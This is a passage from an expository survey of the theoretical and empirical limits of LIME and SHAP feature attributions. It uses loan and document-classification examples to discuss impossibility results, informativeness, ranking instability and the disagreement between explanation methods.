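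Averaging can also hide a feature that matters. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) describes a model with three features, the first of which is a switch. If the switch is on, the output copies the second feature, and otherwise it copies the third. When all three features are on, the switch belongs to a minimal sufficient set but scores exactly zero. Learning that the switch is on raises the average output by 1/4 when only the second feature is known and lowers it by 1/4 when only the third is known, so the two effects cancel. The zero score hides the switch's role in the model, though a defender can again say that it is the correct average.

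Among the four-feature functions, 61.72% have at least one input for which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, though this happens for only about 10% of inputs across all the functions. An irrelevant feature gets the top score on at least one input in 1.9% of functions, and on about one input in 630 overall. For larger models, the proof guarantees a very large number of functions in which some irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score. That number is only about the square root of the number of all possible functions, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is among trained models. Huang and Marques-Silva list the distribution of such functions as an open question.

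Huang and Marques-Silva say that the NeurIPS conference rejected their refutation paper in 2023, while *Communications of the ACM* accepted an extensively revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### Corrected scores and new axioms

Huang and Marques-Silva proposed listing all the minimal sufficient sets instead and ranking features by how often they appear, with more weight for smaller sets. The alarm's power supply would then score zero and the sensors would tie. But the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. They also argued that a repaired Shapley value is unlikely to be quick to compute. If it were zero for exactly the irrelevant features, computing it would show which features are relevant. That problem is NP-complete for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are quick to compute, so the repaired value would have no fast algorithm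 for those circuits unless P = NP.

*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) found a related problem in models that switch between formulas, where a feature can get a Shapley score even if the formula being applied doesn't use it. Suppose a lender uses one formula for new customers and another for existing ones, only the second formula includes savings, and all the features are independent. A new customer's savings still get a score because, in half of the orders in which features can be added, savings come before customer status, when the average still includes the formula for existing customers. If a fifth of applicants are existing customers, the score is a tenth of what savings would get if that formula applied to everyone. The paper also showed that LIME has difficulty identifying the locally important features in such models.

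Their alternative, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each person's prediction becomes when an analyst refits the model without a given feature. It groups people with similar patterns of losses and gives everyone in a group the group's average, which reduces the influence of formulas that don't apply to the person. But it requires training data with known outcomes and a new model for every omitted feature. It therefore measures how much a feature helps prediction, rather than explaining one fixed model from its inputs and outputs.

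Others have defended the axioms by adding to them. Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked what a financial analyst would expect of scores for words. One of their axioms requires that a word's score not be negative if replacing the baseline word with it never lowers the output, whatever the other words are. They proved that Baseline Shapley satisfies this. In their example, FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, rated a sentence reporting strong earnings at about 0.94 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the neutral baseline sentence at −0.04. The word "strong" received 0.95 of the difference, and the small amounts for the other phrases nearly cancelled out.

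Chen and Guo argue that if a method behaves well in cases where we know what to expect, it deserves more trust in other cases. This is reasonable, but the theorem covers only the clear cases, and it doesn't answer Huang and Marques-Silva. Switching on the alarm's power never lowers the output, so the axiom rules out a negative score for the power but allows a positive one. With a baseline in which the power is off and no sensor has tripped, Baseline Shapley gives the power a score of 1/4 and each sensor −1/12.

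## Proofs about how little a score reveals of a complex model

The loan rule from the opening example (a high income, plus either a clean record or a guarantor) has the same Shapley values, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, as a points score that reacts differently when the applicant loses a safeguard. Knowing that the model is a yes-or-no rule doesn't help much. Suppose a second bank lends to anyone with a high income, and also to anyone with both a clean record and a guarantor. Adding this applicant's features in all six orders and averaging their contributions gives 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 again. But if the applicant no longer has a high income, the first bank refuses the loan and the second bank still grants it.

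With three yes-or-no features, 128 rules approve this applicant, and six of them produce exactly this list. The list therefore rules out 122 rules, but that isn't enough to answer a simple question about losing one's income. Nobody can check every possible rule this way for a neural network or a deep decision tree, so researchers have instead proved how much a score leaves undetermined for such models.

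### Guessing a direction from a score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. Someone must answer a yes-or-no question about how a model behaves near one input, using only the attributions. For example, an applicant with savings of 25,000 might ask whether saving a little more would raise their credit score.

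Suppose that two lenders each add up points for separate features, and that applicants' savings are spread evenly between 0 and 40,000. The lenders differ only in the points they give for savings:

| Savings (thousands) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from lender 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 60 |
| Points from lender 2 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 30 |

The points change in a straight line between these values. Both lenders give this applicant 45 points for savings, and both give 40 on average, so savings get a SHAP score of +5 at each. The other features' scores are also the same at both lenders. But another thousand in savings would add a point at lender 1 and subtract a point at lender 2.

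Someone who sees only the scores has to give the same answer for both lenders. If they say "saving more would help" with probability $p$, they are right about lender 1 with probability $p$ and right about lender 2 with probability $1-p$. Sensitivity is the chance of saying yes when the answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of saying no when it is no, each for the least favourable model. The theorem follows from the same reasoning:

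$$\text{specificity}\;\le\;1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A perfect test would score 1 on both. Tossing a coin without looking at the explanation already reaches the bound, so in the worst case the attributions don't improve the test.

The theorem covers every attribution method that has completeness and linearity, which includes SHAP and also integrated gradients, a white-box method. It assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that one can change a function far from the input without changing it nearby. Piecewise-linear functions allow this, and neural networks can represent them. It also assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, since otherwise changes there would not affect the score. As with the two lenders, the proof takes one model for each possible answer to the question and adjusts the models far from the input until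 their attributions match.

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the prediction, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its default version for tabular data still fails on this example. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* describes how this version divides each feature's range into four bins with equal shares of the data and records only whether an altered copy falls into the same bin as the original. When a model adds up a separate term for each feature, a feature's coefficient is therefore the average output in the applicant's bin minus the average in the other three. For both lenders this is 45 − 38⅓, or 6⅔.

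The sign of a score can mislead, as can its size. If $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average output of the function $x^2$ is 1/3. An input of 0.5 therefore gets a score of 1/4 − 1/3, or −1/12, although raising the input would raise the output. The sign gives the wrong direction for half of all inputs.

Because a worst-case theorem doesn't establish that trained models behave this badly, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on several data sets and tested how well people could use attributions to answer questions about the networks. SHAP did about as well as chance on most of the tasks. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data. Nobody had built these networks to make SHAP fail, so the experiments are stronger evidence of a practical problem than the theorem alone. The experiments cover only the interventional version of SHAP, and Bilodeau and colleagues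 accept that linear models and simple models of tabular data may not have the problem.

They propose instead to choose the question first and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. The applicant's question takes two runs, one with savings of 25,000 and one with savings of 26,000. Questions about how several features behave together take many more runs, because the tests have to cover combinations of changes, and each extra feature that can be changed or left alone doubles the number of combinations. Testing every combination is therefore infeasible for photographs, but for ten features it takes no more computation than an exact SHAP calculation, which has to cover just as many combinations.

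Repeated queries use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they are as model-agnostic as SHAP. SHAP also runs the model on many inputs, but it has trouble with the question about savings because it averages the outputs into a number that measures something else, not because it treats the model as a black box.

### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) wanted a result that, unlike Bilodeau and colleagues', doesn't depend on a question fixed in advance. They start with a class of models that the recipient of the explanation considers possible. When the recipient learns the prediction for one input, they can rule out the models that predict something else for it. When they also learn the explanation, they can rule out the models that have a different one. In the loan example, 128 rules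 remain after the prediction and six after the explanation.

Counting does not work for infinite classes, so they measure a class by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs at random, give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average success over many such draws:

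$$R_n(\mathcal F)=E\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\right].$$

An explanation is informative if the set of models that share it is strictly less complex than the set that share only the prediction. Repeating the prediction is perfectly faithful but fails this test, because it rules out no further models. A gradient passes if the recipient knows that the model is linear, because only one linear function fits both the prediction and the gradient. It fails if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, because the gradient at one point does not constrain the function's values at other points.

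The outcome for SHAP was less obvious, because SHAP averages over inputs far from the one it explains. Günther and colleagues point out that with $d$ features, the SHAP values give $d$ equations for $2^d-1$ unknown averages. Ten features give ten equations for 1,023 unknowns. How much these equations restrict the model depends on how flexible the model is.

For decision trees of unlimited depth, they proved that interventional SHAP values are never informative. An applicant's values depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, almost nobody else has exactly the same income or savings. A deep tree can put each of a thousand other people into a separate box, small enough to exclude every feature value the applicant has. It can then assign those people any outputs and use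 the rest of the space to produce the required SHAP values. Seeing the applicant's scores therefore doesn't help anyone predict the model's output for the other thousand. Collecting scores for more people doesn't help either if each set is uninformative in this sense.

The same holds for additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature, if those functions can be trees of unlimited depth. This is striking because additive models are the best case for SHAP. If $g_j$ is the function for feature $j$, its interventional score is

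$$\phi_j(x)=g_j(x_j)-E[g_j(X_j)],$$

which is exactly how far that feature moves this prediction from the average. The score is correct, but it doesn't limit what $g_j$ does at any other value.

Related features cause problems for explanations even when the function is simple and the grid is known. Günther and colleagues showed that when two features always have the same value in the data, one can produce any explanation by choosing the model's outputs for unequal values, without changing its predictions for real inputs. This theorem describes, in terms of information, the same problem as the earlier example of the three banks and the home-owners.

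"Uninformative" is a technical term here, and people do learn something from some of the explanations it covers. The SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so anyone who has them and the prediction can work out the average. A refused applicant could learn the lender's overall approval rate this way, even if the model is a very deep tree. Günther and colleagues call such an explanation "non-trivial" because it rules out some models. It still counts as uninformative because the average doesn't restrict the outputs for any finite sample of people. Their statement that such explanations carry no tangible information is therefore stronger than what they proved.

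A defender might also object that a local explanation is only meant to account for one decision, not to help anyone reconstruct the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods probe the model on other inputs, so an explanation must limit what the model could be doing on other inputs, and it is fair to ask how much. The reply is convincing for an applicant who wants to know what to change, or an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats other people. It matters less to someone who only wants to divide this prediction among the input features.

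SHAP becomes informative when the recipient knows enough about the model. It is enough to know that the model is constant on each cell of a known grid, provided the data reach every cell, or that it is a decision tree with a known maximum depth. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ leaves, which limits the number of separate regions where it can give arbitrary outputs. But the theorem holds for any finite $K$, even a thousand, and requires only that the complexity falls by some amount, so it doesn't show that SHAP is useful for trees of the depth people actually train. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure the amount of information.

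The other remedy is to supply more than a point and a score:

- A gradient becomes informative if it comes with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated distance, provided the model's gradients are bounded.
- An anchor is a rule such as "income above 40,000 and no past default" together with the share of matching inputs that get the same decision. If the share is 100%, it is informative even for trees of unlimited depth. If it is 99%, it is not.
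- A counterfactual is an input that gets a different decision. If it is provably the nearest one, everything closer gets the same decision, so it is informative. Practical software searches for a nearby input and rarely proves that it is the nearest.

In each case, the extra information is a guarantee about a whole region. The proofs already assume exact calculation, so better sampling would not change the negative results, which also hold when the developer is honest.

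### Rankings after retraining

Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values over many predictions and rank the features by the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, asked what happens to such a ranking when someone retrains the model with a different random seed. They considered three requirements. The ranking should agree with each model's own attributions, it should be the same for every retrained model, and it should put every pair of features in order. (They call the last requirement "complete", but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up.)

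Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so a lender's model can rely mainly on either. One training run produces a model that gives more credit to income, and another produces one that gives more to the debt ratio. A ranking that orders every pair of features must put one of these two first, say income. If the ranking is the same for all models, it contradicts the second model's attributions. So no ranking can meet all three requirements. The proof assumes only that two such models exist, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property, and they have checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant.

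If training treats two features symmetrically, each ranks higher half the time. On a breast-cancer data set, one such pair swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable rankings in 68% of them.

Their predictions of how uneven the credit will be are less reliable. For gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, an idealised model predicts that the favoured feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the credit of the other, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.9, the predicted ratio is 5.26. In their tests, which counted how often the trees split on each feature, the ratio was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth three. They describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction, and the impossibility result does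 not depend on it.

Their solution is to stop ranking every pair of features. They train many models, average the absolute SHAP values and report a tie when the difference is too small to trust. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flipped. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting default in general, but not an applicant refused by one particular model, because the average includes models that had no part in the decision. The method also requires retraining, which someone with access only to inputs and outputs cannot do.

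This result applies to any ranking, including one read directly from a model's weights, so it is not an argument against model-agnostic methods in particular. The retrained models really do differ, and SHAP may describe each of them correctly.

### Where the guarantees hold

The positive results mostly concern models that people could have understood without these methods. For a linear model, anyone who knows how far a feature is from its average can recover its coefficient by dividing the interventional SHAP score by that distance. The coefficient answers the applicant's question about savings.

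*Explaining the Explainer*, by Garreau and von Luxburg, proved that when LIME explains a linear model, each feature's coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, and unused features get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the constant of proportionality differs between features. They tested a model with ten features that computed $10x_1-10x_2$ and ignored the other eight. LIME correctly gave those eight about zero, but it gave the first two 11.4 and −4.1, although they matter equally. Changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53 made the second feature's coefficient disappear. They advised against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients. They also found that the surrogate's prediction for the input generally has an error that more samples will not remove.

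That analysis used a much simpler version of LIME, with different distance weights and with bins taken from an ideal bell curve instead of from the data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* covers the default software and confirms that linear models get proportional coefficients and zeros for unused features. Unused features also get zeros in non-linear models. Because of the bins, all inputs in the same combination of bins get the same explanation, and an input that crosses a boundary may get a completely different one. For models that divide the inputs into boxes, as decision trees do, the paper found artefacts that can mislead.

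Similar results exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) proves that LIME gives meaningful explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) proves the same for linear models and elementary shape detectors. It also shows that for smooth models, LIME's coefficient for an image patch is close to the sum of the integrated gradients over the patch. This gives LIME users some reassurance, but the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to integrated gradients.

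These guarantees are a reasonable minimum, since a method that fails on a linear model shouldn't be trusted on a neural network. Passing is weak evidence about how the method will do on the network, though, or even on other simple models. The counterexamples that Bilodeau and colleagues used are additive and piecewise linear, like the two lenders' models. SHAP's guarantee for additive models holds for both lenders, because savings put the applicant 5 points above average at each. But the guarantee is about the distance from the average, and the applicant asked about the slope. Each can be worked out from the other only if the model is linear.

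For an additive model, a partial remedy is to compute scores for many applicants and plot them against savings. Lender 1's plot would be a rising line, and lender 2's would rise until savings reach 20,000 and then fall. This works because the points for savings don't depend on anything else and change gradually. If the model has interactions, applicants with the same savings can have different scores, and the plot no longer shows what would happen to any one of them if their savings changed.

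A smooth model can still have misleading SHAP scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives several small models with misleading scores, including cases where a relevant feature, in Huang and Marques-Silva's sense, scores exactly zero. One family of these models is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the output cannot change faster than a fixed rate.

How far the negative theorems apply in practice therefore depends on how complicated trained models are, which the theorems don't establish. A network could in principle memorise a different output for every customer, but training may well produce a much smoother function. SHAP's near-chance results on trained networks suggest that many are too complicated for SHAP to be informative, though the better results for LIME and gradients on tabular data suggest that some are fairly regular near a given input. Günther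 and colleagues note that researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, for which a gradient is informative, but nobody knows how low the curvature must be for the gradient to be useful. An outsider can't establish a limit on a model's curvature by running the model, because a function can always change sharply between two tested inputs, so the assurance has to come from the developer or from an examination of the model's internals.

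## Experiments on faithfulness and stability

The proofs show how LIME and SHAP can fail, but not how often they fail on the models people train. Many researchers have run experiments to find out, including Bilodeau and colleagues, who found that SHAP mostly did about as well as chance. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large neural network, so researchers have nothing to compare an attribution with. They instead explain simple models whose workings they know, delete the features with high scores to see what happens to the prediction, or check how well an explanation predicts the model's output on new perturbations. Stability is easier to test, because it only requires computing an explanation more than once.

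### Models with a known answer

"Why Should I Trust You?", the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, tested whether LIME could find the words a classifier had used to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. The classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any one review, and LIME listed ten words for each prediction. On average, the list contained more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews. A procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

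LIME did well on this test, but the test was easy. LIME's list was as long as the longest correct answer, and the measure did not penalize extra words. It also ignored the size, sign and order of the scores LIME gave to words. A person could also have understood these classifiers without LIME.

Amoukou and Brunel set a harder test with models that switch between formulas. In the simplest, the output is $x_1+x_2$ when a switch feature is zero or below, and $x_3+x_4$ otherwise. Leaving out the switch, they checked whether the two features in use had the two highest scores. Shapley values found 41% of the features in use and LIME found 53%. A global method, which gives every input the same ranking, found 50%. On two more complicated models, Shapley values found 30% and 44%, and LIME found 43% and 44%.

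The 41% figure is lower than exact Shapley values would give. Every feature in this model is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so a feature's exact Shapley value is 3/4 of its value if the current formula uses it, and 1/4 if only the other formula does. Ranking features by those scores would find about 80% of the ones in use. Something else in the experiment must account for the difference between 41% and 80%, so the result is weaker evidence against the Shapley value than it looks. Still, exact Shapley values would miss about one in five of the features in use, which is unimpressive for a model with only six features and independent inputs.

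### Deleting the features with high scores

When a model is too complex to interpret directly, researchers often test an explanation by removing features in order of their scores and recording how fast the model's output falls. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring features should lower the output the most.

In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on a neural network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. LIME divides an image into regions called superpixels, usually with algorithms such as Quickshift and SLIC, which suit photographs better than documents. They compared these algorithms with plain grids and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text.

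| Regions | Agreement between reruns | Fit of LIME's line ($R^2$) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

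The deletion score summarises the network's confidence as black patches cover the page, starting with the highest-scoring region. The insertion score starts from a black page and restores the regions in the same order.

Text boxes had the best deletion and insertion scores. Quickshift had a better deletion score than the 4 × 4 grid but the worst insertion score in the table. With Quickshift, the network's confidence was close to zero for most of the test, whether the top regions were being removed or restored. This suggests that the network fails on almost any page with irregular black holes. Such pages are off-distribution, so a drop in confidence on them, and therefore a good deletion score, is poor evidence about which regions mattered on the intact page.

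One remedy is to delete the top features from the training data too, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) points out that people often use these explanations without access to the underlying model, so they can't retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model, which may use features that the original ignored.

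A deletion test can favour an explanation that shares its assumptions. LIME had fitted its linear model to pages with black patches, and the test then scored it on the same kind of pages. Amoukou and Brunel's deletion test, on two real data sets, measured how much predictive performance fell when they set features to zero. Their method R-LOCO mostly won, but it also scores features by the loss of predictive performance.

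The document study also has a more practical finding, which doesn't depend on deletion scores. Many pages in this collection carry identification codes that reveal the type of document, and earlier work had found that networks often rely on them. Telnoff and colleagues looked at 60 pages, and LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15 of them. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five regions only five times, and on the other ten the code's average rank was about 39. The network and the pages were the same, so whether a user would notice the shortcut depended on their choice of regions. The comparison covers only pages where text boxes succeeded, so it can't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss.

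### Nudging features instead of removing them

A small change to a feature is less likely to produce a bizarre input. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) borrows a technique from software testing for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The tester specifies relations that should hold between outputs and counts violations. For example, if an explanation scores one feature higher than another, a small change to the first should change the prediction more than a small change to the second.

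They trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict ratings of red wine. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine, all of them ensembles of decision trees.

| Result | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging the top feature did not move the prediction more than nudging the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
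| The effects of the top two features were out of proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |
| Rank correlation between scores and effects | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |

A random ranking would fail the check in the first row about half the time, and its rank correlation would be about zero, so both methods clearly did better than chance. But comparing the top feature with the bottom one is about the easiest test of a ranking, and on the wine data, which has eleven related chemical measurements, both methods failed it for a fifth to a quarter of inputs. The sizes of the scores were much less reliable than their order.

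Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. In the earlier example of a lender that adds one point per thousand in savings, an applicant with average savings gets a SHAP score of zero for savings. That score is correct because it measures distance from the average, but a small change in savings would still change the result, so the test could count a violation. Some of SHAP's failures are probably of this kind. They matter to users who read SHAP scores as sensitivities, but they aren't calculation errors. LIME's coefficients are closer to slopes, which may be why it did somewhat better on most of these checks.

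### How much of the model the line captures

In the loan example, the fitted line captured 73% of the variation in the model's outputs, an $R^2$ of 0.73.

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured $R^2$ for 18 neural networks, three designs on each of six tabular data sets. LIME averaged 0.50, with results ranging from 0.026 for a network that predicts types of forest cover to 0.946 for one that predicts income. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found a median of 0.545 for a random forest that predicts income, and the document study's figures were similar or lower. In these tests, linear explanations typically missed about half of the variation in the model's output around the input, so they often worked less well than Ribeiro and colleagues had said.

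A good fit doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either, since $R^2$ depends on which copies one tests and how one describes them. When Patel switched LIME's default binning back on, the median $R^2$ rose to about 0.62 because a line fitted the same forest's predictions better when LIME described the copies in terms of bins.

SHAP has no equivalent warning. Its scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline output by construction, even for a model where the scores are useless, and in Patel's 3,240 SHAP explanations they did so to within rounding error.

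### Running the same explanation twice

The simplest kind of instability appears when someone repeats the calculation with a new random seed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP five times on the same trained models and inputs, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. For a transformer network trained on ten features of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about the top feature 42.9% of the time. The problem was much smaller on two small data sets, about German credit applicants and diabetes, where the usual top feature ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

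The scores had hardly moved, and the distance between two runs' scores almost never reached the reference level Hwang and colleagues had set. But several features had similar scores, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. Someone who saw the scores might reasonably conclude that the features were roughly tied, but many people receive only a ranked list, and they would see a different main reason from one run to the next. This happened even when the prediction was confident. In one example, two runs explained the same confident refusal of credit with top-three lists that had no feature in common.

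For the borrowers, this noise comes mainly from the background sample, since the computing budget covered all 1,024 combinations of the ten features and left little else to chance. Each run compared the borrower with a different hundred people, and its result was correct for that comparison. But the hundred people stand in for the whole population, so from the user's point of view the differences between runs are sampling error.

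SHAP can be much steadier when only the sampled feature combinations vary between runs. Patel reran it this way, and the median rank correlation between two runs was 0.997. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) likewise found SHAP scores to be almost deterministic on two data sets. SHAP can therefore be stable or unstable, depending on what a rerun changes.

LIME was noisier than SHAP in Patel's study. The rank correlation between repeated LIME runs was 0.944, and age's share of all the scores varied about five times as much as it did with SHAP. But each SHAP explanation ran the model 60,000 times (1,500 feature combinations on each of 40 background people), while each LIME explanation ran it 5,000 times.

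LIME's noise also depends on the model and the input. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) tested LIME on models that make predictions from sequences of events. LIME's stability with one classifier only roughly predicted its stability with another on the same data (a correlation of 0.43). LIME also became less stable as the sequences got longer, and the drop was much larger for a neural network than for boosted trees. In the document study too, agreement between reruns fell as the number of regions grew. Each estimate gets worse when LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of copies.

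### Moving to a nearby input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$, they look for the nearby input $x'$ that maximises

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert},\qquad \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\epsilon .$$

A high value means that a tiny change in the input can change the explanation a lot. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured this for explanations of random forests on standard tabular data sets, with $\epsilon=0.1$, and of neural networks that classify images. On a toy problem with two features, LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network their scores varied considerably between neighbouring points. With handwritten digits, they added noise that barely changed the network's confidence,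 but some of LIME's explanations changed dramatically.

One reply is that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. A random forest's output changes in jumps, so an explanation that never jumped would leave out part of the model's behaviour. The second lender from the earlier example strongly supports this reply. Its points for savings rise until savings reach 20,000 and then fall, so an applicant with 19,900 would gain from saving a little more, while one with 20,100 would lose. Both get 49.9 points for savings and a SHAP score of +9.9. SHAP is perfectly stable here, but a faithful answer to "should I save more?" must change from yes to no.

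The example also weakens a natural defence of the test, that the prediction had hardly changed, because both applicants get the same prediction even though the model responds to them in opposite ways.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this objection and accept that an engineer debugging a model may want an explanation that follows its every quirk. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data needs the stable part of the model's behaviour. The two researchers suggest that an explanation for this purpose may need to be even more robust than the model. This seems right, but it means that instability is a fault only for some purposes. Like the engineer, an applicant dealing with one particular bank may want an explanation that follows the model's quirks.

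Some theoretical results support the idea that much of the instability comes from the model. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) proved lower bounds on how often SHAP and some other methods give similar explanations for similar inputs, and these bounds depend on how smooth the model is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows that the explanations from a variant of LIME can change no faster than $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and $\sigma$ is the spread of the perturbations. A steeper model or a smaller neighbourhood loosens this limit, so users who want LIME to be more local have to accept a weaker guarantee of stability.

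None of this excuses sampling noise, which has nothing to do with the model's behaviour at $x'$. The ratio above can reflect both. If two runs of LIME on the same input differ, dividing that difference by a very small distance gives a large number even where the model is perfectly smooth. Rerunning the explanation at $x$ several times shows how much it varies from sampling alone. Only a change larger than that needs to be explained by the model's behaviour, which one can then examine by running the model on small steps around both inputs.

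Many users care less about the source of the instability than about whether errors as small as those in their data can cause it. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026) built an index on this idea in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*. They add a small random error to each number in a record, in proportion to its size, just as a customer's stated income might be off by a few percent. Then they measure how much the explanation changes relative to its original size, giving the most weight to the top features. If the main reason for a loan refusal changes when income is off by 2%, the applicant can't rely on that reason, whether LIME or the bank's model caused the change.

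A more stable explanation method is not necessarily more faithful. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, where the correct scores are available. LIME's explanations were the most accurate of the three but the least stable.

### Recoding the same feature

Before a model receives someone's age, a data engineer may round it or sort it into bands. Patel tested whether such a choice affects the explanation. He trained a random forest on census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Without changing the forest, he then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three, five or ten bands, which had either equal widths or equal numbers of people. He explained the predictions for the same 120 people with each version of the data and compared the changes in the explanations with those caused by a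 new random seed alone.

SHAP's score for age changed by more than its seed noise in all six versions, and the median change ranged from 2.4 to 59 times the noise. LIME's score did so only in the two versions with three bands. In the other four, it changed no more than it would from rerunning LIME on the original ages. A study without that comparison could have reported an effect that no one could detect from two single runs.

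The forest's accuracy barely changed, and at most 5.8% of people got a different predicted class. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same but SHAP's score for age changed by more than seed noise would plausibly explain. Feature rankings were far more stable than the magnitudes of the scores, and the top three features were typically the same in every version.

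Much of this comes from the model. Patel proved that for Kernel SHAP, recoding is equivalent to giving the original model a rounded age and a background of people with rounded ages. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 becomes 29. The forest can then no longer distinguish a 22-year-old from a 40-year-old, so age should get a different score. SHAP scores also have to add up to the output, so any change in the prediction must show up in some feature's score, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to read a SHAP score than about a defect in SHAP. "Age contributed 0.05" refers to age as the pipeline encoded it, and the encoding seldom appears next to the score.

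### Switching to another method

Krishna and colleagues used the term "disagreement problem" for cases where two methods explain the same prediction differently. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into it. The interviewees looked at whether the methods named the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They didn't expect the numbers to match, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

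Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures and applied them to six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four white-box methods that use gradients. They used samples large enough that random variation between seeds should have had little effect. For a neural network that predicts the risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods disagreed more on a credit data set with 20 features, and still more on news articles, where each word is a feature. On the articles, most pairs of methods had fewer than 10% of their top 11 words in the same position.

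On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP mostly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when both used the same superpixels. The gradient methods, which score single pixels, disagreed strongly with one another, with a correlation of 0.001 for one pair. LIME and Kernel SHAP may have agreed more because grouping thousands of pixels into a few regions left fewer features to rank, much as grouping made LIME more stable on documents.

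Disagreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that any of them is unfaithful, because they can measure different things. Suppose a lender's linear model adds three points to a score per thousand of income and one point per thousand of savings, and an applicant has average income and savings 10,000 above average. The gradient is three times as large for income as for savings, but the SHAP values are 0 for income and 10 for savings. Both results are correct, since the gradient measures how the score would change if a feature changed, while SHAP measures the effect of the applicant's distance from the average. "The most important feature" therefore has no single meaning, even for a linear model. This is a problem because charts from the different methods look much alike.

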